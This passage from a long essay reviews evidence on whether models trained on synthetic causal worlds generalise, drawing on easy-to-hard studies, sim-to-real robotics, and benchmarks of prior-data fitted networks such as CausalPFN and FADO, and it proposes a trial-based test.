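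A developer could train a similar evaluator on synthetic worlds. The evaluator might usefully detect that an answer about a real drug ignores what happened to the patient, but it would be no better than the solver at judging whether the answer assumes the right equation.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Both of those studies divided questions into a few broad groups. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used ten levels and found much weaker transfer. They also measured difficulty differently, using the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six public tests. Their method, which comes from educational testing, assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

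1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A program can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit thousands of marked answer sheets.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each test's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models by SFT on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest in neighbouring groups and faded with distance. On distant groups, models often did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest group did well on the next few, but their performance fell quickly from the middle of the range onwards. On another test, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

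Part of the disagreement with Hase probably comes from how people judge difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one mathematics test and −0.08 on another. A set of questions that people consider hard may therefore include many that are easy for models, and a good score on it doesn't necessarily show that a model has generalized to much harder questions. RLCausal showed a similar mismatch, since its intervention questions were easier for models than its association questions.

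Kordi's experiments are also limited because they used only SFT, which transferred poorly in some of the causal studies as well, and never mixed difficulty levels. Mixing levels or increasing difficulty gradually, as CauSim does with worlds of growing size, could work better. Other findings conflict. According to Kordi, a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the hardest examples beat training on all of them, while a 2024 study by Ding and colleagues found the best results when training and test questions were equally difficult.

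Models trained with reinforcement learning can still fail to generalize from easy problems to harder ones. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks where they could see which strategy a model was using. Their models learned a correct strategy and solved problems like those in training, but did not reliably apply it to harder ones, such as problems with more solutions. The failure was not due to a weak starting model or reward hacking. Training on one-to-one tasks, where a solver can derive the answer with more certainty, restored much of the accuracy and the use of the correct strategy, even though those tasks were less like the final test.

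This may be useful for teaching abduction. It might be better to begin with worlds in which the outcome determines the noise exactly, as in the example of the student's exam mark, than with worlds in which several noise values fit the outcome.

### Making reality one more variation

Designers of synthetic worlds also face a gap between the artificial system and the real one, a problem roboticists have long dealt with. Training a robot in a simulator is quick and safe, but no simulator gets friction, lighting or motors exactly right. One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's appearance or physics from one training run to the next. If the variation is wide enough, the real world should look to the system like one more variation. PFNs depend on much the same idea, but their training varies causal models instead of simulated robots and their surroundings.

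Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used domain randomization to locate objects on a table. They trained a network on simple, unrealistic simulated scenes with random colours, patterns and lights, slightly different camera positions and up to ten irrelevant objects. They then tested it on 480 photographs of a real table, placing each object on a grid so that they knew its true position. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Its training carried over to real photographs, but testing it only in simulation would have understated its error by a factor of at least three.

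*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a more ambitious case from OpenAI, a system trained entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a cube with five robotic fingers. The training method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. The program regularly tests the system at the edge of the current range for a setting such as friction, then widens the range if the system does well and narrows it if the system does badly. The system's network also has a memory, so it can adjust to the particular hand and cube during a trial.

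Randomisation helped most clearly in the part of the system that estimates the cube's position from camera images. Without randomisation, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, it was off by 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The researchers compared several ways of training the hand on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. The table gives the average number of targets reached in a row, with a maximum of 50.

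| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, tested again on the updated robot | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The second and third systems had nearly the same score in simulation, yet one scored about five times as high as the other on the real hand. Each real score comes from only ten trials, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The system in the first row had averaged 18.8 on the real hand in the earlier project, and Akkaya and colleagues think its score fell because both the robot and the simulation had changed since then.

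Across all seven systems tested on the real hand, the correlation between simulated and real scores was about 0.69. Simulated scores were therefore informative, but a team without a robot would have chosen the second system over the third.

### A guarantee and its conditions

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that domain randomisation can work without any real training data. In their setting, a simulator can produce M different worlds, one of which matches reality, but nobody knows which. Training finds the behaviour with the best average reward over all M. The robot then acts in the real world for H steps. The gap is the difference between the reward it earns and the reward it could have earned if its designers had known the real world from the start. The proof shows that the gap is at most of the order of

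D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits how long the robot needs, on average, to get from any situation to any other. The square root is what makes this useful. If the robot acts for a hundred times as many steps, the bound grows only about tenfold, so the loss per step falls to roughly a tenth.

The result depends on several conditions:

- One of the simulated worlds must match the real one. If there are infinitely many, training must have a reasonable chance of drawing a world close to the real one, and the trained behaviour must earn similar rewards in worlds that close together.
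- The robot must be able to recover from its mistakes, because it has to be able to get from any situation to any other in a limited time.
- The robot needs a memory, so that it can use what has happened so far to adapt to the world it is in.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also give examples in which the loss per step never shrinks because the robot cannot recover, or because too few of the simulated worlds are close to the real one.

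*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises the bound for growing steeply with the number of candidate simulators. It proposes fitting the mix of simulated worlds to existing data from the real system before training starts. A designer of synthetic causal worlds could do the same with hospital records, giving less weight to worlds that rarely produce tables like those in the records.

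Counterfactual questions do not meet these conditions. The robot can succeed without knowing exactly which world it is in, because if two worlds respond identically to everything it might do, the same behaviour earns the same reward in both. A doctor choosing a treatment in worlds A and B from the critics' case is in the same position, but someone asking whether a recovered patient needed the treatment has to know which world it is, because the answer differs between them. The proof measures success by what happens after an action, and nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have recovered without the treatment.

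Mistakes are also harder to correct with counterfactual questions than in robotics. A robot that drops a block can pick it up and try another grip, but the woman with the headache cannot go back to noon and not take the tablet to see whether the answer was right.

### Robotics in 2025 and 2026

Training in simulation is now routine in robotics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes four-legged robots that cross rough ground, robots that assemble parts and drones that beat human champions in races, all of which relied on simulation. Much is still hard to simulate, including soft objects, contact between surfaces, worn components and people. A robot may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) gives the example of simulated robots taking shortcuts through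 places they shouldn't be able to cross, and concludes that tests on physical robots remain important.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well the robot does in each. Engineers only need to close the performance gap. For example, many combinations of a block's weight and its friction with the table produce the same movement when the block is pushed, so a robot trained in a simulator with the wrong combination can still push the real block.

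Whether the robot could have lifted the block depends on the block's weight, so a simulator that has the weight wrong may answer incorrectly even if it predicts every push correctly. Engineers can check the answer by having the robot lift the block, which still weighs the same. They couldn't do this if the block had broken during the push, just as doctors can't try another treatment on a patient who has died.

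The survey also gives a general recipe for moving from simulation to reality. Engineers build as accurate a simulation as they can, choose methods that tolerate the remaining errors, and train the robot. They then test the robot in the real world, adjust the simulation based on the results, and train again. The successes in the survey therefore often come from repeated correction. For example, OpenAI's team sent the same commands to its real and simulated robot hands, measured how the joints moved, and adjusted the simulation until the movements matched more closely.

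### Where the checks came from

The researchers in the easy-to-hard studies had answers to the hard questions, which they withheld from training and used to measure success. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they needed such answers and that their results may not extend to questions nobody can reliably label, such as unsolved scientific ones. Kordi's difficulty scale also depends on marked answers, so it cannot rate a question that nobody can mark.

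In Sun's experiments, the researchers used the hard answers both to compute the final score and to decide when to stop reinforcement learning, which they did by checking accuracy on 500 separate problems from all five levels. A developer with no hard answers would have had to choose the stopping point another way and might have ended up with a worse model.

Some researchers study questions that are harder to check, but these can usually still be checked in some way. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tests whether training on mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers helps with problems whose answers are too varied for simple software to mark. A language model judges the varied answers. It can make mistakes, but a mathematician could in principle review its verdicts. For the headache question, neither the judge nor a reviewer would have anything to compare the verdict with.

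In robotics, failure is usually obvious. The hand drops the block, or the network misjudges an object's position by several centimetres. Developers of counterfactual models can't see their failures this way. If two models scored similarly in synthetic worlds, as two of OpenAI's robotics systems did in simulation, one might be five times as good as the other on real questions, and nobody would know which.

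A designer can still partly correct the set of synthetic worlds by comparing their average effects with the results of trials and dropping the worlds that don't fit, much as OpenAI's team used measurements of the real hand to correct its simulator. But no trial would distinguish world A from world B, or show how the noise is arranged in the gardener's problem.

### Harder questions and different questions

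The comparison also assumes that a real counterfactual is a harder version of a synthetic one. In each study, the task stayed the same while its difficulty or the accuracy of the setting changed. In Hase's studies, the third-grade and college science questions were all multiple choice with one right answer. Sun's easy and hard problems came from the same collection of competition mathematics. OpenAI's robot hand had the same fingers, block and targets in the simulator as in the laboratory.

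The student who practised an extra hour and scored five marks above average shows three ways in which a question can become more difficult:

1. The school gives the equations, but there are twenty of them, covering sleep, homework, attendance and so on. The solver has more noise terms to infer and more calculations to do. This is a harder question of the same kind, and the easy-to-hard results apply to it directly, including Kordi's warning about large jumps.
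2. The school gives its records but no equations. The solver has to find the causal model first, so success on the twenty-equation version is only weak evidence of success here.
3. The school has run a perfect trial of practice, but nobody knows the correlation ρ between a student's two possible marks. As before, the answer could be anything from 0 to 3 marks above average if ρ is between 0 and 1, and more skill doesn't narrow that range.

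Many real questions combine a long calculation, an uncertain causal graph and a dependence on noise that no trial can reveal. A question about a patient's death may involve all three. Better calculation would help, since a solver that makes fewer errors will more reliably reach the conclusion its assumptions imply. The easy-to-hard studies give reasonable grounds to expect better calculation, at least on problems not much harder than those in training, but much less reason to expect better assumptions.

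### How much the successes count

Supporters of synthetic training can reasonably reply that success across many gaps where answers can be checked is some evidence about one where they can't. Researchers have crossed several quite different gaps, and each once looked uncertain. If skills learned in artificial settings usually failed outside them, networks would have repeatedly failed on real photographs, blocks and hard exams. A model also doesn't get worse at finding an answer just because nobody can check it.

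How strongly easy-to-hard and simulation-to-reality successes support synthetic training for counterfactuals depends on how likely those successes would have been if such training didn't work. Suppose someone is 30% confident that synthetic training will make models reliable on real counterfactual questions that come without a causal model. They then learn of three independent successes in other areas, each of which was certain to happen if the training works. If each had a 50% chance of happening otherwise, their confidence should rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5³), or about 77%. If each had a 90% chance otherwise, it should rise only to about 37%.

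The second figure seems closer to the truth for robotics. Engineers who can see a failure and correct the simulator will often succeed eventually, whether or not first attempts usually work. Tobin's network deserves more weight because it worked on real photographs without any training on them. Hase's results also deserve more weight because the models in the easy condition received no hard examples. But the hand that averaged 2.7 targets out of 50 and Kordi's models that got worse after training show what to expect at least some of the time when nobody can make corrections.

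Researchers could improve this evidence by recording first attempts. A team would train a model, freeze it, and predict how well it would do on a new kind of task before looking at the results. The success rate over many such attempts, including the failures that researchers tend to leave out of papers, would better indicate how well models will do on questions that allow no second attempt.

Even a high success rate would be evidence only about the parts of a real question that better reasoning or knowledge can settle. It would provide no evidence about the recovered patient, who could live in world A or world B, because the robots and exam-takers would have done equally well whichever world she lived in.

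## What tests on real data have shown

Successes in robotics and on exams are only indirect evidence about causal questions. Some researchers have tested networks trained on synthetic worlds more directly, using data that did not come from the generators that produced their training data. Nearly all of these tests involve prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which read a table of records and estimate what a treatment would do. Researchers usually know less about the right answers when the data are more realistic.

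### Real people with invented outcomes

One compromise is to keep real people's characteristics and invent the rest. For example, a researcher might take the ages, weights and blood pressures of a thousand real patients, then write equations for how each would fare with and without a drug. The patients are as varied as real ones, and the researcher knows both outcomes for each. The ACIC 2016 benchmark works this way. RealCause instead fits a model to real records, including outcomes, and uses it to generate new people. Both kinds of benchmark are called semi-synthetic.

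*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* compares ten methods on ACIC 2016 and on two RealCause datasets about job training and later earnings. The untrained workers in the two job-training datasets come from different national surveys, the PSID and the CPS. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of six methods in estimating the average effect for people with given characteristics. Errors for job training are in thousands of dollars.

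| Method | ACIC 2016 | Job training, PSID | Job training, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 1.8 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Do-PFN | 5.6 | 19.3 | 9.0 |
| CausalFM | 4.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| TabPFN with an X-learner | 1.1 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| TabPFN with a DR-learner | 1.1 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| CFRNet | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The X-learner and DR-learner are standard procedures for estimating an effect from ordinary predictions, which here come from TabPFN. CFRNet is a network trained from scratch on each dataset. CausalPFN did fairly well throughout, while Do-PFN and CausalFM did poorly. These benchmarks assume that the table includes every common cause of treatment and outcome, which suits CausalPFN. But CausalFM's back-door network relies on the same assumption, so this can't fully explain why CausalPFN did better.

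TabPFN with an X-learner ranked first of the ten methods on ACIC 2016 and last on both job-training datasets. Reporting only one of these benchmarks could therefore have given a misleading picture of its performance.

*Position* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Alicia Curth and colleagues (2021) changed the outcome equations of IHDP, another popular benchmark, to make the treatment effect linear. The people in the data stayed the same, but the ranking of the methods changed considerably. *Position* also cites two criticisms of synthetic tests by Gentzel and colleagues (2019). The first is that researchers often design the tests for their own methods, which can unintentionally favour those methods. The second is that researchers can only include what they know how to model, so the tests leave out "unknown unknowns".

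RealCause avoids hand-written outcome equations, but Poinsot and colleagues found it unstable. They began with a version of IHDP whose true average effect was 4.02 and reproduced RealCause's published error of 0.17. Changing only the random seed raised the error to 0.38 on average. With a fixed seed and 100 different versions of the dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The ranking of methods also changed. The job-training results above are averaged over 40 generated datasets, which reduces the effect of randomness but doesn't correct any bias in the fitted model.

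RealCause also generates a person's two outcomes independently, like the separate coins in the plant problem. Danisman and colleagues therefore used it as a hard test of joint learning, which trains a network to predict both outcomes together. Joint learning still reduced Do-PFN's typical error in estimating the average effect from 89% of the true effect to 31%. The error of Use What You Know fell from 76% to 48% when the user provided no causal facts, but did not fall significantly when the model received them. CausalPFN did not improve significantly either.

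The 89% is a poor result for the original Do-PFN, which was accurate on new worlds from its own generator. Robertson and colleagues had reported encouraging results on two real datasets, one about smartphone sales and the other about law students' grades. Nobody knows the true effects in either dataset, so they simulated outcomes from a widely accepted causal graph and compared Do-PFN's answers with those. Do-PFN came closer to the simulated outcomes than other methods that weren't given the graph. If the graph is wrong, Do-PFN could match the simulated outcomes closely and still be wrong about the real effects. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly synthetic.

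### Simulations modelled on medical records

Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, tested PFNs in two simulations based closely on real medical data. One examines how a surgical cut made during an endoscopic procedure affects the risk of pancreatitis, and the other how chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery affects the risk of death or recurrence within five years.

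The researchers turned each patient characteristic into a yes-or-no variable and grouped patients who had the same combination of characteristics, which gave 14 groups in the pancreatitis data and 98 in the cancer data. For each group, they recorded how often patients received the treatment and how often the outcome occurred with and without it. They used these frequencies to generate 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes (200, 500 and 1,000 patients). The true average effect was 6.2 percentage points for pancreatitis and 10.1 for cancer. The datasets included every common cause of treatment and outcome, as CausalPFN requires.

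The next table shows results for 1,000 patients. "Error" is the average error in percentage points, ignoring its sign, and "coverage" is how often a method's 95% range contained the true effect. Logistic regression, XGBoost (a common machine-learning program) and TabPFN each predicted every patient's outcome with and without treatment, and the researchers averaged the differences.

| Method | Pancreatitis: error | Pancreatitis: coverage | Cancer: error | Cancer: coverage |
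|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.0 | 19.0% | 10.5 | 19.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.7 | 94.5% | 0.4 | 95.4% |
| XGBoost | 0.2 | 95.3% | 1.4 | 93.1% |
| TabPFN | 2.6 | 88.1% | 3.6 | 86.4% |
| CausalPFN | 3.1 | 54.3% | 2.0 | 67.6% |

CausalPFN removed much of the bias in the raw comparison, but its uncertainty ranges were much too narrow. In the pancreatitis data, they contained the correct answer 76.3% of the time with 200 patients. This share fell as the datasets grew, because the ranges narrowed while the average error stayed at about three points.

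CausalPFN beat some of the other methods on certain measures. On the cancer data, its mean squared error was slightly lower than XGBoost's. Logistic regression did much worse than CausalPFN there, with an average error of 8.2 points, when the researchers used it to weight patients by their chance of treatment instead of to predict their outcomes. CausalPFN took ten seconds or less, while TabPFN took hours on the larger datasets because it had to repeat its predictions hundreds of times to produce a range.

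Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) say in *CausalPFN* that their network's uncertainty estimates are calibrated. Mourao and colleagues point out that the earlier check of its uncertainty ranges did not try to imitate real applications. Their own study covers only two situations and uses only yes-or-no variables, so CausalPFN may do better on other kinds of data. They could not include Do-PFN because it handles only continuous outcomes.

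*Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) describes another way to make synthetic data realistic. The user draws a causal graph, and a language model supplies the mechanisms. In the paper's example, the model reads a sentence about the weather and gives the probabilities that a runner will go to the gym or run outside. The program records the background facts behind each case so that it can calculate counterfactuals. This gives both outcomes for each person without hand-written equations, but the effects are implied by the language model's training text and may differ from real ones.

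### Checking an estimate against a trial

The economist Robert LaLonde (1986) devised a way to check an estimate against a measured effect. He used data from the National Supported Work programme, which randomly assigned people to receive job training or not. Comparing the two groups' later earnings gives a trustworthy estimate of the training's average effect. A researcher can then replace the trial's untrained group with people from an ordinary survey and see whether a statistical method still recovers that estimate.

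Suppose the trained group earned $6,000 a year and the trial's untrained group earned $5,000, an effect of $1,000. If the people in the survey earned $15,000 because most already had steady jobs, a raw comparison would make training appear to lower earnings by $9,000 a year. A good method would use age, schooling and past earnings to recover an effect of about $1,000. The job-training results in the first table don't make this comparison, because RealCause generated both the outcomes and the true effects.

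In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) tested PFNs on a much larger set of 124 randomized trials. FADO is a PFN that estimates, for every column of a table, how much the outcome would change if someone changed that column. They gave it the tr data and compared its estimate of the treatment's effect with the difference in outcome between each trial's two groups. The correlation was 0.85 for FADO and 0.96 for CausalPFN, which, unlike FADO, was designed to estimate the effect of a chosen treatment.

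These correlations are high, but the task was easier than LaLonde's. The networks received the randomized data, so subtracting one group's average from the other's would have scored a perfect 1. Correlation also ignores scale, so a network that halved every effect would also score 1. The result shows that the networks can read real trial data reasonably well, but the task didn't test whether they can correct for hidden or visible differences between people who chose a treatment and people who didn't.

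FADO did worse on a harder version of the task, which used data from a marketing experiment. A retailer chose customers at random to receive an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added misleading columns to the data, including a "leak", which was a copy of the outcome (whether the customer visited) with noise added. Changing the leak could not make anyone visit the website, so its true effect was zero, but FADO estimated it as 1.03. FADO also underestimated the effect of the e-mail, at −0.01.

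In purely synthetic tests, FADO correctly estimated that columns caused by the outcome had almost exactly zero effect on it. When the researchers combined real characteristics with invented outcomes, its average estimate for such columns, or leaks, was between 0.35 and 1.12, depending on the setting. FADO may have done worse partly because the leaks were closer copies of the outcome than the columns in the synthetic tests. Even so, its success on synthetic data did not reliably indicate how it would handle the retailer's data.

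CausalPFN also reports competitive results on uplift tasks, which use trials like the retailer's. A network ranks customers by how much an e-mail would change their behaviour. Researchers can check the ranking by comparing highly ranked customers who received the e-mail with highly ranked customers who didn't. This is a finer test than a single average for all customers, but it still measures the effect on a group.

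### When researchers know every individual effect

Researchers know a treatment's effect on every real person in one situation, when the outcome was measured before the treatment began. The effect is then zero for everyone, because a treatment can't change something that happened before it. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* uses this fact in three randomized trials, one of HIV drugs and two of cash bonuses for unemployed people who found work. The networks had to estimate each treatment's effect on an earlier measurement, such as a patient's immune-cell count or a worker's previous earnings.

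CausalFM made smaller errors than CausalPFN and Do-PFN in all three trials. In one of the bonus trials, Do-PFN's mean squared error was nearly 80 times CausalFM's, mostly because Do-PFN estimated an average effect where there was none.

But a program that always output zero would get a perfect score on this test. TabPFN had the lowest error in two of the trials when a single model covered both treated and untreated people. Mourao and colleagues explain that this approach tends to pull estimates towards zero, which is a fault when a treatment works. A useful test would therefore also include nonzero effects. In a synthetic test of this kind, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly when the researchers doubled the true effect. CausalPFN's estimates shifted even when the researchers changed only the confounding and not the effect.

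Danisman and colleagues tested the networks on data from twins, treating the heavier and lighter twin at birth as the same person under two conditions. Each network predicted one twin's yes-or-no outcome from the other's. Networks trained by joint learning had mean squared errors 22% to 48% lower than those of the original versions, which used a guessed correlation between the two outcomes. The original versions matched them only when the guess was close to the correlation reported for real twins (0.5 to 0.7).

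This is the closest these studies come to testing abduction on real outcomes, because the network has to use one twin's outcome to infer hidden factors that also affect the other. However, twins are different people, so the heavier twin's outcome is not what would have happened to the lighter twin at a higher weight. The correlation between twins' outcomes may also differ from the correlation between one patient's outcomes with and without a drug.

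A network could match all 124 trials exactly and still be wrong about whether a particular patient would have recovered without treatment, because a trial would give the same results in world A, where the treatment does nothing, as in world B, where it reverses every outcome. Good scores on trials are evidence that a network estimates average effects well, so they justify more trust only in the part of its answer about an individual that depends on those averages.

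### A physical system with known mechanisms

Engineers can build a real system whose mechanisms they understand and then measure the effect of every control. The Causal Chambers project has done this with a light tunnel, a device in which a computer can set coloured lights and other components separately while sensors record the results. Flaxman and colleagues gave FADO 10,000 records from the tunnel and asked it what affects one light sensor's reading.

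The table compares its estimates with the measured effects and with estimates from a standard adjustment that used the tunnel's published causal graph. Each figure is the change in the reading, in standard deviations, when the column rises from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

| Column | Measured effect | FADO | Adjustment using the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
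| Green light | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Blue light | 1.70 | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| Electric current sensor | 0 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Infrared sensor | 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

FADO's largest estimated effect was for the infrared sensor, which only measures light and can't affect the other sensor's reading. It also underestimated the effects of all three lights. The experiment set the controls at random, so there was no confounding, and ordinary regression recovered the lights' effects well. FADO's uncertainty was highest for the sensors whose effects it got wrong, which would have given a careful user some warning.

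The tunnel is only one device, and FADO is meant to rank causes rather than measure them precisely. But physical systems have an advantage over medical trials, because an engineer can return the lights to the same settings and change only one. This comes close to running the same case twice, though small random variations will differ between the runs. Poinsot and colleagues call for more experiments that approach counterfactual outcomes in this way.

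### The defence of synthetic experiments

Poinsot and colleagues argue that researchers still need synthetic tests, because no real dataset contains the correct answers to counterfactual questions. A synthetic test also lets a researcher change one thing at a time, such as the amount of noise or hidden confounding, and see when a method fails. Poinsot and colleagues blame the poor reputation of these tests on how researchers design them, often with simple equations that satisfy every assumption of the method being tested.

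One experiment supports the argument well. Researchers trained CausalNF, a method for estimating counterfactuals, on data from two worlds that produce the same records but have different counterfactuals. Its estimates consistently matched the same world, and had large errors whenever the other was true. Real records could not have revealed this bias, because they would look the same in either world.

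They want researchers to state which worlds, questions and data a test covers, how the program generates them, and how often each kind appears. They also recommend starting with a simple world and adding one complication at a time, including some that break the method's assumptions.

The main argument for testing on real data is that only real data can contain factors nobody thought to simulate. Poinsot and colleagues accept this and see real experiments as a complement to synthetic ones, but they note that trials are expensive and sometimes unethical.

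The results above give both sides some support. FADO's trouble with the light tunnel shows why good synthetic scores are not enough. But Mourao and colleagues used simulation to discover that CausalPFN was overconfident. A single trial could not have shown this, because it gives only one uncertain estimate of the effect, and measuring coverage takes many datasets with a known answer. Their simulation was informative because a separate team had built it from medical records, without using CausalPFN's generator.

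When a real trial and a simulation disagree about an average effect, researchers should trust the trial. Trials can't confirm whether an answer about an individual counterfactual is correct, though, and a synthetic test can show only how a model behaves under stated assumptions.

### Designing a more decisive test

All of these tests used networks that read tables. The studies described earlier that trained language models on synthetic counterfactuals did not score the models against results from real trials. CauSim's medical worlds were computer programs, and UniCo's tests in medicine and law measured whether a model's reasoning was consistent with its answers. A decisive test would have to compare a trained language model's predictions with events that nobody could have calculated in advance.

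The test should compare two copies of the same model, one trained on synthetic counterfactuals and the other on an equal amount of mathematics, so that any difference is due to the causal practice and not to extra training in general. The researchers would freeze both copies before anyone saw the results. They should use trials nobody has published yet, because a language model may remember the findings of published ones.

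The first part would test average effects, using an updated form of LaLonde's comparison. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020) and *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (2023) recommend discarding some of a trial's participants in a biased way, so that the remaining data resemble observational data. Estimates from the remaining data can then be checked against the result of the full trial.

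Suppose a trial of the pharmacy's cold remedy has 400 people with mild colds and 400 with severe ones, and half of each group take the remedy. Among people with mild colds, 80% of those who take it recover quickly, compared with 60% of those who don't. For severe colds, the figures are 40% and 20%. The remedy raises the chance of a quick recovery by 20 percentage points in both groups. The researchers then randomly discard three quarters of the treated people with severe colds and three quarters of the untreated people with mild ones.

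| Remaining group | Mild colds | Severe colds | Quick recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 200 | 50 | 72% |
| Did not take it | 50 | 200 | 28% |

The raw difference is now 44 points. A model given the severity of each cold should adjust for it and answer 20. In half of the questions, the researchers would remove the severity column, and the right response would then be a range or an estimate with stated assumptions about the missing data. Choosing which people to discard can favour some methods, so a separate team should do it.

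The second part would test predictions about individuals, as Pearl suggested for aspirin. People who often get headaches would toss a coin each time to decide whether to take aspirin. The models would be given data on half of each person's headaches and would predict the outcomes of the rest. A model that correctly inferred who benefits from aspirin should do better than one that predicted the average for everyone. Pairs of runs in a light tunnel could test the same skill with much less variation between cases.

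Some questions should have no single answer, as in worlds A and B, to identify models that have learned to answer every question with certainty.

The first part would need many trials. Suppose each model has to say which of two treatments did better, and causal practice raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. If exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of the trials, the researchers would need about 230 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly twice as many as in the collection used to test FADO. The researchers would not have to collect the data again. They would mostly need staff time, access to confidential records and time to wait for enough unpublished trials.

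The headache study would need new participants. With 200 people and 12 headaches each, the models would make 1,200 predictions. That would be enough to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points, though the estimate would be somewhat less precise because one person's headaches tend to be alike. At two headaches a month, the study would last six months. Most of the cost would be recruiting and keeping participants, since aspirin is cheap. The study would have to exclude anyone who could not safely take aspirin or safely leave a headache untreated.
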